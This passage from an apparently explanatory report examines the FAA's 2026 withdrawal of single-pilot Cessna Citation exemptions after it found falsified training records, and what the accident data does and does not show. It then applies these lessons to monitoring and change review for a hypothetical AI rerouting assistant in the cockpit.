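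The manufacturers therefore mainly dispute the evidence, while the unions mainly dispute the standard of proof. Manufacturers could settle much of the dispute over evidence by publishing data on their systems. More data alone wouldn't settle the dispute over the standard, because regulators would first have to decide how much an applicant must show about situations nobody has thought of. Manufacturers also have an interest in selling aircraft, and unions have an interest in protecting jobs.

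### The Citation exemptions

Approval depends on someone continuing to meet its conditions. In late September 2026, the FAA ended a scheme that had let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation jets certified for two pilots. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) traces the scheme to 1984, when the agency granted Cessna the first exemption.

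Some people had objected to that exemption on safety grounds. The FAA answered that no data specifically showed that flying similar Citations, certified under the rules for smaller aircraft, with one pilot was less safe than flying these models with two. That lack of data does not show that the two are equally safe. The FAA also expected the exemption to produce data that would help it decide whether to change the rules.

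Later the FAA gave exemptions to training companies, which trained and tested pilots and endorsed their logbooks. In 2024 it began a detailed review after learning that some companies were training pilots under other companies' exemptions. The FAA found incomplete records, flight training done in a ground training device, and improper tests, some with falsified records. In one category of training company, 13 of the 14 exemption holders lost their exemptions or were refused an extension for breaking the conditions or not answering the FAA's requests for information.

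The scheme made such problems hard to notice. A training company had no further role once a pilot had the endorsement, and the FAA thinks pilots were probably unaware when the company's exemption ended. A pilot could therefore keep flying alone in good faith without legal permission. By contrast, under *N 8900.746* (2025), FAA inspectors keep updating their assessment of each single-pilot charter company's risks after certification.

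The notice mentions two accidents. In May 2025, a Citation crash killed six people aboard and injured eight on the ground. The FAA found that the pilot had received an improper test six months before the crash. In December 2025, another Citation that required two pilots crashed in North Carolina without a qualified second pilot aboard. Investigators had not determined the probable cause of either accident, so neither shows that a second pilot or a proper test would have prevented it.

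The FAA also reviewed 18 years of accidents. The older Citations, exempted to fly with one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of single-pilot Citation models certified under the rules for smaller aircraft. This suggests that the exempted aircraft, their pilots or their training were worse in some way, but it doesn't measure the benefit of a second pilot, because both groups flew with one. AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reports that FAA head Bryan Bedford instead described it as a comparison with two-pilot operations.

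The rate is also per aircraft, not per flight hour. If the exempted jets each flew twice as many hours as the others, the two groups would have the same hourly rate, but if they flew half as many, their hourly rate would be four times that of the others. After more than 40 years of a scheme that was supposed to produce data, the FAA's notice gives no accident rate per flight hour. Anyone approving a new operation should decide at the start which data the operator must report.

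Business aviation groups asked for a 90-day pause and a joint working group (Ryan, 2026, *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*). They objected that the "all-or-nothing" decision punished operators who had followed the rules along with those who had not. Bedford conceded in October that the FAA could have worked better with the industry. He was open to restoring single-pilot flying through extra training and aircraft modifications, but said the FAA would still require an equivalent level of safety. The FAA had announced no policy change or timeline (Ryan, 2026, *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*).

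The Citation case involved no AI, but an AI assistant would depend on a similar chain of organizations. A software supplier retrains it, a training company teaches pilots how it behaves, and an airline lets one pilot rely on it. To avoid the same problem, the airline could check before every flight that the aircraft has an approved software version and that the pilot has trained on it. If either check failed, a second pilot would have to stay at the controls.

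### What to watch in service

EASA suggests asking applicants how they will detect declining performance, changes in the data, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour after approval. The next table applies this to the rerouting assistant, using invented thresholds.

| What to watch | What a change could mean | When to reopen the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatches that pilots report | The assistant or the pilots' expectations have changed. | 10 or more in a month, when 5 are normal |
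| Time pilots take to accept a route | Pilots are accepting routes by habit. | Half of all acceptances take less than two seconds. |
| Age of the weather data | The assistant is planning with an old picture. | More than 1 route in 100 uses data over ten minutes old. |
| Proposed changes of side | The assumed rate was wrong. | More than two per 1,000 flight hours |
| Interrupted rests | Pilots have to take over while groggy more often than planned. | More than 1 rest in 20 |
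| Software and training records | Pilots are using a version they haven't trained on. | Any case |

If reports arrive at random and average five a month, the first threshold of ten or more in a month would cause a false alarm about once in two and a half years. If the true rate doubled, the airline would notice in about two months on average. A lower threshold would detect the change sooner but lead to more unnecessary investigations.

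The airline should also investigate any sharp fall in mismatch reports. Pilots may have learned to predict the assistant, or they may have stopped checking it. The airline can't tell which from the reports alone, because pilots don't report mismatches they don't notice. It could compare the assistant's recorded routes with the routes pilots say they expected on a sample of ordinary flights. It could also repeat the simulator test of the southern route every year with pilots who use the assistant regularly.

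The airline should reopen the assessment after some events even if they happen only once. One is a dangerous mismatch of a kind that isn't on the hazard list, because it shows that the original search was incomplete. Another is the failure of a safeguard when the pilot needed it. The airline should also reopen the assessment if it discovers that a key assumption was false, for example because pilots routinely let a woken colleague take part in decisions too soon.

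Planned changes need a review before they take effect. These include retraining the assistant, switching weather suppliers, flying in a region with different storms, connecting another system that can command the autopilot, and lengthening the duty day. Rutten and colleagues assumed that eMCO would not change the limits on pilots' flying time, and doubted that it would bring economic benefits unless those limits changed. An airline might therefore ask for longer duty periods later, and a safety case built on the old limits wouldn't cover the extra fatigue.

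The size of the review can depend on the change. A new colour for the route line might need only a short test with pilots, while moving from two pilots to one would reopen the whole safety case. Retraining the model falls in between. The FAA expects every new version of a learned system to go through safety assurance. A supplier that wants to release monthly updates would therefore need tests it can repeat every month, including some with pilots who haven't seen the new version.
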